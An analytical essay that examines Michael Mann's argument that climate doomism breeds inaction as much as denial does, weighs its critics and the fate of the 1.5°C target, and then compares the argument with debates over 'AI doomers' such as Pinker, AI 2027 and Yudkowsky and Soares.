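# Doomism as the new denial: Michael Mann's argument about climate fatalism and its parallel in debates over AI doom

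## Mann's argument that doomism serves inaction

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to avert catastrophic warming, so trying is pointless. The American climate scientist Michael Mann made it a main target of his book *The New Climate War* (2021). He argued that telling people it is too late helps the opponents of climate policy as much as telling them nothing is wrong. Critics have since made a similar charge against people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence may kill everyone. In both debates, people often confuse the claim that disaster is inevitable with the claim that it will happen unless somebody takes particular steps to prevent it. Whether Mann's argument is right depends largely on which claim he is criticizing.

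Mann came to the subject after being attacked over his own research. In 1998 he and his colleagues published a reconstruction of past temperatures in the northern hemisphere. Its graph, roughly level for centuries and then rising steeply, became famous as the "hockey stick". *Climate Deniers Shift Tactics to ‘Inactivism’*, a January 2021 interview in Scientific American, reports that thieves later took his emails, government bodies investigated him and strangers threatened to kill him. He told Schipani, in *Neither Doom, Nor Denial*, that somebody also sent him an envelope of white powder. Mann blames fossil fuel companies and their allies for the campaign, and in *The New Climate War* he says the same opponents are behind a new set of arguments.

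### From denial to inactivism

Visible fires, floods and melting ice have made it hard to insist that nothing is happening. Mann argues that the people who used to deny the science have therefore moved to a "softer form of denialism" built on "deception, distraction and delay" (p. 3 of his book, quoted in Pirani, 2021). He calls these efforts inactivism.

In the interview with Scientific American, Mann sorts the methods under words beginning with D. Deflection turns attention from companies to consumers, and his example is the oil company BP, which promoted the personal carbon footprint calculator. Division sets climate advocates against each other. He cites a 2020 email to journalists from CRC Advisors, a public relations firm, which suggested that the Green New Deal, a plan backed by white environmentalists, would hurt minority communities. His example of delay is conservative funding for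 legislation that blocks clean energy. He also lists despair and doomism, which fit less easily. An oil company could plausibly write the other messages itself, but doomism comes mostly from people who are terrified of climate change.

The central passage is on page 179, and *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024), a study of climate metaphors, reproduces it. Mann first calls exaggerating the climate threat "unhelpful at best", then writes that "doomism today arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial." To explain why, he asks why people should do anything if catastrophic warming really were inevitable and they had no power to avert it.

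The slogan that usually accompanies this argument, "doomism is the new denialism", is not Mann's. *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation* (Szumer, 2021) credits it to Ketan Joshi, a writer on climate and energy, who added that doomism was also "the new fossil fuel profit protectionism". A writer for Common Dreams has since attributed a version of the slogan to Mann. It is blunter than anything on page 179, where Mann uses the word "arguably" and says that doomism "potentially" leads to the same inaction as denial.

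The year before, *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) had also classed doomism as an argument for delay. The paper sorted such arguments by which of four claims they reject: that we have a responsibility to act, that transformative changes are necessary, that cutting emissions is desirable given the costs, or that it is still possible. It placed doomism in the last group, which it named "surrender".

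### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Doomists persuade people that catastrophe is inevitable, which is false.
2. If catastrophe is inevitable, nobody has a reason to pay for preventing it.
3. People who accept this stop acting.
4. Doomism therefore has the same result as denial, and by now a larger one.

Step 2 is elementary decision theory, and it holds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p if nobody acts, and that some action lowers it by d. Call the loss from a catastrophe L and the cost of the action C. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Acting has an expected loss of (p − d) × L, plus C. Acting is the better choice when

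d × L > C

and p has dropped out. How likely disaster is does not settle whether to act. What matters is how far the action changes that likelihood.

A denier sets L near zero, claiming there is no serious loss to prevent, while a doomist accepts that the loss is enormous but sets d near zero, claiming nothing will prevent it. Both make the left-hand side close to zero, so both advise doing nothing. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates, and assume a climate programme that costs $2 trillion.

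| View | d | L | d × L | Worth $2 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 percentage points | $100 trillion | $5 trillion | Yes |
| Denier | 5 percentage points | $1 trillion | $0.05 trillion | No |
| Doomist | 0 | $100 trillion | 0 | No |
| Exaggerator | 5 percentage points | $1,000 trillion | $50 trillion | Yes, easily |

Mann opens the passage by objecting to exaggeration but supports his complaint with a point about inevitability. Exaggerating the damage does not by itself imply that it is inevitable. Someone who overstates the damage tenfold is wrong about the science, but the error strengthens the case for acting.

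The formula also shows why a conditional warning is so different from doomism. Someone who says that catastrophe is almost certain if emissions keep rising, but unlikely if they fall fast, sounds as grim as any doomist, and p is close to 1 for both. But the warning also puts d close to 1, its maximum, so no view in the table gives a better reason to act.

Exaggeration can still lower d in less direct ways. One is to exaggerate speed, because if the end is ten years off, a new energy system has no time to matter. Scientists made a similar complaint about "The Uninhabitable Earth", a New York Magazine article. In a review for Science Feedback, a site that checks claims about science, one of them called it "pure hyperbole" to suggest that the planet could become uninhabitable on anything like the article's timescale. The other way is that people who hear that a threat is vast may conclude, with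 no further argument, that nothing they do could affect it. That would lower perceived efficacy, meaning how effective they think a proposed action would be, without changing the real d. Experiments, rather than the logic of page 179, would have to show whether audiences respond that way.

Step 1 depends on whether the real d is above zero, and the evidence favours Mann. *Climate fatalism is just as wrong as climate denial* (Joshi, 2025) responds to the veteran environmentalist David Suzuki, who had declared the fight lost. Joshi points out that warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide people emit, so every tonne not emitted reduces warming. He also cites an estimate that existing policies prevent several billion tonnes of emissions a year, equal to 4% to 15% of global emissions in 2020. This puts d above zero but does not establish how large it is.

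The best-known scientific argument for doomism is that thawing Arctic permafrost has already released enough methane to make extinction-level warming unavoidable. Doomists who make this argument point to an episode of sudden warming about 55 million years ago. According to Harvard Gazette (2024), Mann replied that the claim fits neither current knowledge of that episode nor present-day evidence. He told Schipani that a massive methane release did not cause the ancient warming.

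Mann rejects the formula's picture of "catastrophe" as one event that either happens or doesn't. He compares warming to walking into a minefield, where each step adds danger, and denies that there is a cliff at 1.5 or 2°C. This strengthens his case, since many worse outcomes can still be prevented after a target is missed. John Gibbons, reviewing the book in The Irish Times (*The New Climate Wars*), found the comparison only partly reassuring, because you can also step straight onto a mine. But Mann does not always treat catastrophe as a matter of degree. *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an extract from Mann and Hotez's book *Science Under Siege* (2025), treats 1.5°C of warming as itself the catastrophe that the world can still avert. Someone who thinks that target is lost then looks like a kind of doomist, even if they are fighting hard to stay below 2.5°C.

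Surveys give step 3 less support than people sometimes think. *Navigating the climate change minefield* cites a survey by de Pinto and colleagues (2019) in which more people opposed climate action for doomist reasons than for sceptical ones. In Australia, according to Szumer, the share of people telling the pollster Roy Morgan that it was "too late" to deal with global warming rose from 15% in 2006 to 28% in 2019. These surveys show that the belief is common, but not that it made anyone stop acting. Someone who never wanted to pay for climate policy may now say "it's too late" because "it's a hoax" has become embarrassing to defend.

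Step 4, the comparison with denial, is the weakest. Gibbons, who broadly admired the book, thought it "probably a stretch". Mann's best defence, in Barnett's *Urgency and Agency*, is that many of those who give in to despair would otherwise be "the first people on the front lines". A committed denier would never have joined a climate march, so the movement loses nothing when he stays at home. This is a fair point about the harm per person, but the total harm also depends on how many people doomism sidelines and how much power the remaining deniers hold.

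### Alarm and alarmism

Mann is more careful in interviews than on page 179. He told Barnett that there is good reason for alarm and that people should admit to feeling it. He distinguishes this from alarmism, an exaggerated level of concern, and advises climate advocates not to accept that label because their opponents will use it to dismiss them. "The truth is bad enough", he says, a phrase that is also a chapter title in the book. He objects to exaggeration here because it is false and damages credibility, especially with moderate conservatives who might otherwise be persuaded. This is a better objection than the one on page 179 because it holds even if exaggeration doesn't make anyone feel helpless.

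When Barnett asked Mann whether alarmism is really as bad as inaction, he answered, "Frankly, no." He is harsher on claims that the world has already passed the point of no return, and calls the distortions of science behind many of them almost as bad as the denialists', if not as bad. The two answers distinguish alarmism from fatalism, a distinction that page 179 blurs.

Mann thinks a good message pairs urgency, the sense that the threat is serious and close, with agency, the sense that what people do can still change the outcome. In the terms above, a speaker should convey both a large L and a d well above zero. He applies this test to the activist Greta Thunberg, who told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she wanted its members to panic. Mann generally dislikes the word "panic", but he defends her use of it, noting that her next sentence was "And then I want you to act."

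Mann also insisted to Barnett that people in despair "are not the enemy" but victims of a framing that others promote. His book is less gentle. In her Science News review, *‘The New Climate War’ exposes tactics of climate change ‘inactivists’*, Carolyn Gramling noted how freely Mann accuses fellow advocates of "friendly fire". He calls the view that cutting emissions is no longer enough to prevent catastrophe "soft doomism", a label that covers some respected scientists.

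If the science showed that nothing could be done, Mann told The Philadelphia Citizen, "I would have to be truthful about that." He objects to doomism because it is false as well as demoralizing, so by his own account he would have to give up the argument if step 1 failed.

### Who benefits and who pays

Mann also claims that hostile interests spread doom on purpose. The four steps do not depend on this claim, because doomism could paralyse people even if nobody spread it deliberately. An oil company could also fund doomism without benefiting from it. It helps to ask separately who gains from the message and who funds it, because the evidence for the two differs greatly in quality.

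Mann's inference about who gains is reasonable. If doom keeps people from demanding climate policy, fossil fuel companies profit from it. Mann and Hotez describe a "twofer" for such interests, in which would-be advocates lose heart and activists turn on the scientists. But these interests benefit only to the extent that doom does keep people from demanding policy. Others gain too. Mann himself says that doom sells magazines, and the social media accounts that specialize in it collect large followings.

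Mann's main example when discussing who funds doomism is Guy McPherson, who by Mann's account gives life on Earth about ten years. Mann told Scientific American that conservative media promote McPherson by airing his interviews, but said of funding from fossil fuel companies, "I have no evidence of that." The magazine's editors added a note on January 14, 2021 that they had corrected "certain assertions" about McPherson and about *Planet of the Humans*, a documentary from Michael Moore, but did not specify which. The remaining claim is that conservative media give McPherson airtime, which a network could do for ratings or to make environmentalists look foolish.

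The documentary comes closer to an example of industry paying to spread fatalism. According to Mann, the American Energy Alliance, an industry advocacy group, spent thousands of dollars promoting it, though that is a small sum for this industry. Joshi considers the film a prime example of fatalism, but Mann describes it as an attack on renewable energy, which is a somewhat different message.

In *Science Under Siege*, Mann and Hotez go further, writing that bots and trolls have "carefully nurtured" the fight between doomers and climate scientists, and that polluters and oil states are inflaming it. Alongside this claim they quote hostile posts, including one from Eliot Jacobson, a self-described doomer with 75,000 followers, who wrote that he loathes Mann and his fellow climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe. Jacobson is a real person stating his own opinion, so his post is not evidence of bots.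 Mann had earlier told Barnett that Russia runs bot armies to frame climate action as "either impossible or fake", again without giving figures. He may be right, but showing it would take account data or payment records, and he offers neither with these claims.

The writer for Common Dreams argues that the oil industry promotes optimism rather than despair. If doom served oil companies, the writer reasons, McPherson and Jacobson would appear prominently at the Heartland Institute, a think tank known for rejecting climate science, but they don't. Chevron's advertising is cheerful. These observations don't come from a systematic search, but they are some evidence against the theory that polluters are pushing despair. Lamb and colleagues attributed no motives to people who use arguments for delay, and said they could not judge who used those arguments or how often.

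Joshi distinguishes the "tactical" fatalism of governments and companies that favour fossil fuels from the "performative" fatalism of big online accounts. He says the people behind those accounts are "not in league with the fossil fuel industry", but that their message has come to resemble the industry's because social media rewards despair.

The resemblance has limits, because the fatalism that industry and its allies openly promote is mostly about the continued use of fossil fuels. In Copland's *Countering climate doomism*, Joshi describes the head of the Minerals Council of Australia treating new coal and gas projects as a settled fact to which climate policy must adjust. Nobody in that example predicts the end of the world, but the message that emissions cannot fall quickly also sets d near zero.

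The US government now makes a similar argument. On February 12, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and with it all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA’s Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions* (2026) disputes the agency's legal reasoning. According to The National Law Review's summary, the agency argues in part that eliminating all US vehicle emissions would have no material effect on the global climate through 2100. In a passage quoted in Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, the agency called the standards "unreasonable given their futility and the immense burdens" they impose. Here d is small because one country's cars are a small part of the problem, not because catastrophe is certain. But a small d is not enough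 to justify inaction when L is very large, and any source of emissions looks minor if emissions are divided finely enough.

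## How climate writers responded

Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about the environment, makes almost the same argument as Mann. In *Climate deniers and climate doomers are more alike*, published in her newsletter Sustainability by Numbers, she says that the two groups send opposite messages but produce the same inaction. Deniers want people to choose to do nothing, while doomers tell them they have no choice. She adds that doomerism deserves at least as much attention as denial because it is growing while denial is shrinking, though she admits that she is going only by her own experience ("n=1, sorry!").

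Some of Ritchie's readers objected. One commented that many so-called doomers expect a dystopia and still work to reduce the harm, and another asked where the data was. They have a point, because Ritchie shows that the two messages recommend the same thing (step 2 of Mann's argument) but not that people who hear the doomers stop acting (step 3).

*I have no future* (2025), a peer-reviewed comment in the journal Environmental Sociology, assumes that doomism is harmful and proposes four messages to counter it: doomism misunderstands the science, limiting warming can still save a great deal, more people support climate action than we tend to think, and the crisis could prompt a change to a fairer system. The third looks the most useful, because many people in despair already know that cutting emissions would limit warming but assume nobody else will back the cuts. An opinion poll might help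 them where a temperature graph won't. The fourth message is riskier, because it could put off the moderate conservatives whom Mann hopes to persuade.

### Who counts as a doomer

Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, has argued for years that warnings of imminent global catastrophe are neither scientifically justified nor politically useful, which might have made him an ally of Mann. But in *The Tragedy of the Climate Wars*, his 2021 review of Mann's book for Issues in Science and Technology, he accuses Mann of tracing every disagreement about solutions back to the fossil fuel industry. Hulme counts 52 mentions of the Koch brothers, industrialists who funded opposition to climate policy, and eight kinds of enemy, all with names beginning with D. He objects that Mann dismisses nuclear power, carbon capture, tree planting and adaptation as "non-solutions", although Mann sees some value in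 several of them elsewhere. This puts people working on them on the same side of the "war" as the oil lobby, along with Hulme himself, whom Mann calls a contrarian.

Mann can reply that the industry has obstructed climate policy, as Hulme concedes. He can also say that a proposal may delay emission cuts whatever its author intends, since people who expect a technology to cool the planet later have an excuse to burn more fossil fuel now. That worry is reasonable, but it justifies criticizing the proposal, not treating its supporters as enemies. Hulme's complaint doesn't weaken the argument about fatalism, because Mann could be right that fatalism is harmful and still mistake too many people for inactivists.

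Nick Gottlieb of Simon Fraser University objects from the left. In *Hope vs Hopium*, he questions whose interests the division into hope and doom serves, and argues that the accusation of doomism mainly shuts down people who doubt that capitalism can solve the problem. He thinks hope does damage too, because it encourages communicators to soften bad news with assurances that the energy transition is inevitable, when it could easily be reversed. He also sees little evidence that doomism is a serious political obstacle.

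Someone who says that only a different economic system can prevent catastrophe is giving a conditional warning. Calling this doomism would be a mistake, because people could still meet the condition, though it may be very hard. It is less clear how often Mann's side makes that mistake. Gottlieb's main example is the writer Rebecca Solnit, who said that "climate doomers" might be to blame if the climate battle is lost. Her remark shows how much some people blame doomers, but it doesn't show that the word silences critics of capitalism.

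The best reply to Gottlieb is that plenty of radicals also reject doomism. A 2023 essay in The New Republic quotes Charlie Heller, a member of an ecosocialist group that helped pass New York's renewable energy law. "Doomism is the worst," he says, though he doesn't want people to be blindly hopeful either. In *Rejecting Climate Doomism*, Diana Stuart also argues against defeatism and calls for far-reaching social and economic change.

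The essay in Common Dreams goes much further than Gottlieb, declaring that "we need doomers". Its writer thinks that unwarranted optimism disables more people than despair does, and cites Pew polling in which about 63% of US citizens did not consider climate the country's most critical issue and fewer than a third of adults wanted to phase out fossil fuels. The writer concludes that hopelessness has not paralysed the country.

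These figures count against Mann's claim that doomism is now a bigger obstacle than denial. If most people have other priorities, despair is probably not what holds them back. But the figures don't show that optimism holds them back either, since people can care more about their rent than about the climate. Mann's side can also still argue, as he and the New Republic essay do, that despair sidelines likely activists.

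The Common Dreams writer also claims that hopeless people fight harder, and gives the example of the Warsaw Ghetto, whose prisoners rebelled only when they had lost all hope. The uprising is a poor model for climate policy. Its fighters had little to lose because they faced near-certain death whatever they did, whereas replacing an energy system takes decades of tedious cooperation from people who have a great deal to lose. The writer doesn't quite believe in doom either, since calling doomers "the key to an eleventh hour reprieve" implies that disaster isn't certain.

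In *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, Jem Bendell cites psychological research to argue that even severe environmental anxiety can motivate activism, and that optimism is associated with less action. The causation could run in either direction, because campaigners may become less optimistic as they learn how slowly governments act.

### Acting after giving up

Mann suggests that Roy Scranton, an American writer and Iraq War veteran, may be "the ultimate doomist". The label fits. Scranton writes that "this civilization is already dead" and that we should realize there is nothing we can do to save ourselves. Yet Szumer, who found solace in Scranton's books during a bad year, argues that such hopelessness can coexist with political action.

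Much of the case is based on what Scranton did in Iraq. Terrified of driving through Baghdad, he followed the advice of an eighteenth-century samurai manual to live as if he were already dead. Every morning he imagined being blown up, shot or burned. Then he told himself that his own survival no longer mattered and that all he had to do was his best to bring everyone else back alive. In the terms of Mann's argument, he no longer believed that his actions would save him, but he still believed that they could save the others. Szumer adds that Camus and Sartre, who wrote at length about death and meaninglessness, were active in the French Resistance.

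So it matters what someone has given up on. *Too Late to Panic?*, a scholarly article about writers it calls eco-miserabilists, examines which kind of hope they reject and which they still rely on. Scranton rejects the hope that our present civilization will survive. He still seems to hope for something after it, and ends one of his books by wondering how people might fight for a world socialist revolution.

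Szumer won't say that we are doomed. He points out that a person's death is final, while a civilization can suffer anything from mild damage to extinction. He sees a "massive difference" between 1.5 and 4°C of warming, and thinks the outcome still depends largely on political choices. Scranton, when pressed by an interviewer, also denied being a doomist and said he didn't know what would happen. This supports Mann's argument a little. If even Scranton retreats when questioned, he shouldn't tell readers that they can do nothing to save themselves, because most of them haven't learned to accept death, as he did with the help of a samurai manual.

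But Szumer also describes a drawback of policing despair. He says activists often talk frankly about grief in private while their organizations remain relentlessly measured in public. People who can't find emotional support in those organizations will look for it in writers like Scranton.

### Soft doomism and the 1.5°C target

Scranton is an obvious candidate for the doomist label. It is harder to say whether the label fits scientists who want emissions to fall fast but think it's too late for that to be enough.

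In *The New Climate War*, Mann described soft doomists as people who stop short of predicting human extinction but imply that catastrophic impacts are unavoidable and that cutting emissions "won't save us from disaster". He said that the protest movement Extinction Rebellion had adopted the basic tenets of soft doomism, even though the group exists to demand action. In *Science Under Siege*, Mann and Hotez define soft doomism as the view that emissions reductions "alone" are not adequate to prevent catastrophic warming. This is very different from the earlier definition, because someone can think we need other measures as well as emission cuts without thinking the cuts are pointless.

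Mann and Hotez apply the label to Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist they call "perfectly well-respected". As evidence, they cite a passage in which Anderson says that much of the climate community is afraid to question the dominant framing "for fear of loss of funding, prestige, etc." They answer that deniers accuse scientists of exaggerating the threat for grant money, and that scientists can't be both overstating and understating it. The two accusations can't both be correct, but one of them could be. Anderson may well be unfair to his colleagues, but an accusation about their motives isn't a claim that catastrophe is unavoidable.

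The other case is James Hansen, the American scientist whose early predictions of warming proved accurate. Hansen argues that researchers have underestimated how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and that continued emissions will therefore push warming past 1.5°C. In late 2023 he tweeted that the United Nations and COP28, that year's UN climate summit, "are lying" and "know the 1.5°C and 2°C global warming targets are dead". He wants research and policy to turn to geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective chemicals into the stratosphere.

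Mann and Hotez reply that rapid cuts this decade could still keep warming below 1.5°C, and that Hansen has confused pessimism about policy with the physics of the climate. They add that geoengineering could have unpredictable side effects and gives polluters an excuse to keep polluting. Their best point is the one about physics, because calling a target "dead" when governments could meet it but probably won't makes the governments' choice look like a law of nature and excuses them for it.

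The 1.5°C target comes from the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. It refers to an average over decades, so one hot year doesn't breach it. In November 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still saying that letting warming exceed 1.5°C would be a "moral failure and deadly negligence".

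Within a year the UN had conceded that the world would pass 1.5°C of warming. Mogensen's *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is 'unavoidable'* covered a September 2026 UN report that projected this would happen within the next few years. On October 21 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its annual report on the gap between countries' pledges and the cuts they need to make. The summary, reproduced by the blog Desdemona Despair in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), calls a larger exceedance "imminent and unavoidable" after decades of insufficient action.

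On UNEP's best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires the world to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The new national pledges would cut them by 11–15% if countries fully carried them out. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the path also requires countries to remove more carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

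| Outlook in UNEP's 2026 report | Warming |
|---|---|
| Best remaining path | 1.7–1.8°C at its peak, about 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Countries' current pledges | 2.6°C this century |
| Current policies | 2.8°C by 2100 |

The figure for pledges comes from Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

Hansen was therefore right about 1.5°C, if the target means never exceeding it. Not everyone defines the target that way. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, described the goal as "no longer viable" in the headline of its *Climate* (2026) page, while UNEP says that countries can still keep the goals of the Paris Agreement within reach by bringing temperatures back down. Hansen may also prove right about 2°C, since present policies lead well beyond it, but UNEP still considers that limit achievable. A finding published in 2026 doesn't show that anybody was lying in 2023.

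The same finding creates a problem for the "soft doomist" label. Mann and Hotez treat 1.5°C of warming as catastrophic. UNEP says the world can no longer avoid it and that even the best path back needs carbon removal as well as emission cuts, so by Mann and Hotez's definition UNEP is now a soft doomist. But UNEP also calls for faster action in its report and says that the future "remains crucially dependent on decisions taken today". Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, called the report "sobering but actionable".

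Mann has also changed his position, telling the Chicago radio station WCPT 820 that the world would very likely miss the 1.5°C "exit" and should take the next one, at 1.6 or 1.7. This is a better position than the one in his book with Hotez, and it fits his long-standing view that there is no single threshold beyond which catastrophe begins.

A claim that may be true shouldn't count as doomism just because it is pessimistic. Mann's promise to be truthful if the science turned hopeless must cover smaller bad news too. A better test is whether the speaker thinks further emissions still make things worse and people can still do something about it. Hansen passes this test, even if his preferred remedy is dangerous, but Guy McPherson, with his ten-year forecast, fails it.

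Mann could reply, perhaps rightly, that many people will hear "1.5 is dead" as "it's too late". But advocates who keep promising 1.5°C until the UN itself gives up will lose credibility, just as Mann says they do when they exaggerate.

### Gates and the "doomsday" outlook

In October 2025 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a large investor in clean energy, accused people who want faster emission cuts of doomism. In *Three tough truths about climate*, addressed to the delegates to COP30, that year's UN climate summit in Brazil, Gates (2025) described a "doomsday view" in which climate change will soon "decimate civilization" and nothing matters more than limiting warming. He called this view wrong and said it leads the climate community to focus too much on near-term emissions goals, at the expense of better ways to improve lives in a warming world.

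Gates wrote that every tenth of a degree of warming prevented is "hugely beneficial", and he still wants emissions to reach zero. But he was concerned that aid budgets are shrinking and that poverty and disease remain bigger threats than climate change to most poor people. He cited a University of Chicago estimate that expected economic growth in poor countries would more than halve projected deaths from climate change.

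Mann and Gates both complain about doom, but Mann thinks it makes people do too little about emissions, while Gates thinks it makes them do too much, too soon. On the logic of d × L > C, exaggeration would more naturally have the effect Gates describes. Both effects could be real, in different audiences. But since Gates complains that fear increases support for climate policy, nobody can simply assume that it reduces it.

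The doomsday view Gates describes also combines two claims, a prediction that civilization will collapse and a judgement that limiting warming should come first. Someone can accept the judgement without the prediction, for example because warming lasts for centuries and does the most harm to people who did little to cause it. Showing that civilization will survive therefore does not settle how fast to cut emissions.

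Mann replied within days in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *You can’t reboot the planet if you crash it* (2025) accuses Gates of repeating "shopworn fossil fuel industry talking points" and of favouring speculative technology over wind and solar power, which already work. Mann says the memo "dismissed the seriousness of the climate crisis", which is unfair to its text. He also says its arguments can't be made in good faith. Hulme had complained of this habit in 2021. In *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’* (2025), Hulme said he fully agreed with Gates.

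Three weeks later, Mann (2025) argued more persuasively in Nature, rejecting both Gates's complacency and the claim that it may be too late. He argued that climate and health are inseparable because warming spreads diseases such as malaria. Gates had told reporters he would accept another 0.1°C of warming in return for getting rid of malaria. By UNEP's estimate, five years of emissions at the current rate add about that much to peak warming. The trade might be excellent if it were available, but spending less on emission cuts doesn't by itself eradicate malaria. A post from The Climate Brink, republished as Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo*, agreed with Gates about the damage from aid cuts but objected that the world can reduce emissions and poverty together. Gates's trade-off is real only where those goals compete for the same money, as they can within an aid budget.

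A critic soon accused Mann's own research centre of "doomism" as well. Mann's colleague Joe Romm had written that Gates's shift away from near-term cuts "could cause the very doomsday scenario he dismisses". In *Joe Romm* (2025), Robert Bradley, who writes for a free-market energy blog, wrote that "Doomism is alive and well" at the centre, despite Mann's advice. But Romm had asked people not to adopt a policy that would make catastrophe more likely. He had not said that catastrophe was inevitable.

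## The same charge in arguments over AI doom

"AI doomer" is a common and often hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity. Most people who accuse AI doomers of doing harm did not get the idea from Mann. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made nearly the whole argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), three years before Mann's *The New Climate War*. The clearest attempt to apply climate experience to AI is *Notes from the other existential risk*, an August 2026 essay by a climate campaigner who doesn't mention Mann. Some climate sceptics also compare the two debates, but only because they think both alarms are false.

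### Pinker on fatalism

In an essay adapted from his book, Pinker lists several harms of apocalyptic thinking and calls fatalism "the greatest danger of all". If humanity is screwed, he asks, "why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" Mann asks nearly the same question on page 179. Pinker later confirmed in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) that he had been introducing the topic of "fatalism and its dangers". AI is one of the doomsdays he has in mind, along with nanobots and teenagers who brew viruses in their bedrooms.

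But Pinker fears that people will no longer give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons, and he considers climate change and nuclear war real threats. He compares annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, the computer date fault that people expected to cause chaos on January 1, 2000. He is therefore complaining that imaginary dooms make people give up on preventing real ones, whereas Mann argues that doomism about warming makes people give up on preventing warming. Pinker can't easily apply Mann's version to AI, because if no AI catastrophe is coming, nothing is lost when people stop trying to prevent one.

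His version therefore holds only if the danger from AI is small. Freitas-Groff (2018) objected in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that complaining about wasted resources begs the question, since whether they are wasted depends on whether the risk is serious. Some of Pinker's reasons for doubting the risk also look weaker now. Alexander (2026) reports in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that in 2022 Pinker guessed larger models would go on making elementary mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. The next generation did that sum easily. That doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, but it makes the Y2K comparison harder to defend.

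Pinker also warns that false alarms provoke rash action, and gives the Cold War "missile gap" and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as examples. This warning is in some tension with his worry about fatalism, much as Gates's complaint about doom is with Mann's.

In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the philosopher Torres looked for data behind a related claim Pinker borrows, that fear of collapse makes Americans unhappy, and found none. Torres replied that fear "can also be a great motivator" and had been one in Torres's own career. That is weak evidence, because people paralysed by fear would not have become writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Pinker's evidence isn't much better. He cites a survey in which most people who expected our way of life to end within a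 century agreed that they should look after their own.

Pinker returned to the subject in 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. The subheading of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) suggests that "doomerism may be counterproductive", but the letter also makes a different objection, that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". His November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens by ridiculing a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. In a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that they disagree only about "the nature of the machine". Their disagreement is mainly about p, the chance of catastrophe, rather than whether warnings demoralize people.

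### Cliff edges and fear

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, makes a better case that doom messaging backfires, because its argument doesn't require the danger to be imaginary. The campaigner writes that people came to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, so when 2024 turned out hotter than that, the movement had to explain that it hadn't lost. The campaigner sees AI advocates creating a similar cliff edge by arguing over when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) will arrive and which tests would detect it.

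*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project, shows the danger. In its darker ending, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. If that date passes without catastrophe, sceptics will treat the forecast as a failed prophecy. If the AI systems it describes arrive on schedule, some readers may decide that catastrophe can no longer be prevented. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the group now expects an AI that can match an AI lab's researchers in 2027, and thinks that if this AI then makes itself rapidly smarter, "we're in a very bad position". Readers can easily miss that a very bad position still leaves some hope, and that the forecast applies only "on our current path".

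The campaigner also recalls in the essay that years of doomsday messaging produced "a lot of denial and helplessness", and thinks AI advocates are repeating the mistake by leading with bioweapons, coups and cyberattacks. At a recent UN meeting on AI governance, the loudest applause went to a call to action about AI's effects on children. Some people who take AI risk seriously also worry that a movement may attract fewer people if it can describe only what it wants to avoid, and not a future worth having.

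The campaigner has long experience, so this testimony deserves some weight. But the campaigner doesn't measure the helplessness or separate it from other causes, such as governments that kept disappointing people. The essay also credits the school strikes with helping to shift climate politics, and Greta Thunberg, who started them, told her audience to panic.

The same essay contains a warning for people who accuse others of doomism. The campaigner writes that the climate movement treated adaptation as surrender for years, and that in 1992 Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness". Preparations for floods and heat suffered as a result. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, now argue that society must also adapt to advanced AI, because its development gets harder to control as more developers become able to build it. Calling these researchers defeatists would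 repeat Gore's mistake, though he had changed his mind by 2008.

### A warning with a demand attached

The best-known recent statement of AI doom is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task, it will kill everyone. They want governments to agree to stop work on superintelligence and to monitor the computer chips needed to build it. The last chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope".

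Most people who get called doomers don't think catastrophe is certain. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, describes how people in Silicon Valley began asking each other for their "P(doom)", the probability of an AI doomsday. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered 15%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Wennerberg. Pinker reports that Alexander's estimates run from one in five to one in three. None of these estimates implies that catastrophe is unavoidable, or even more likely than not.

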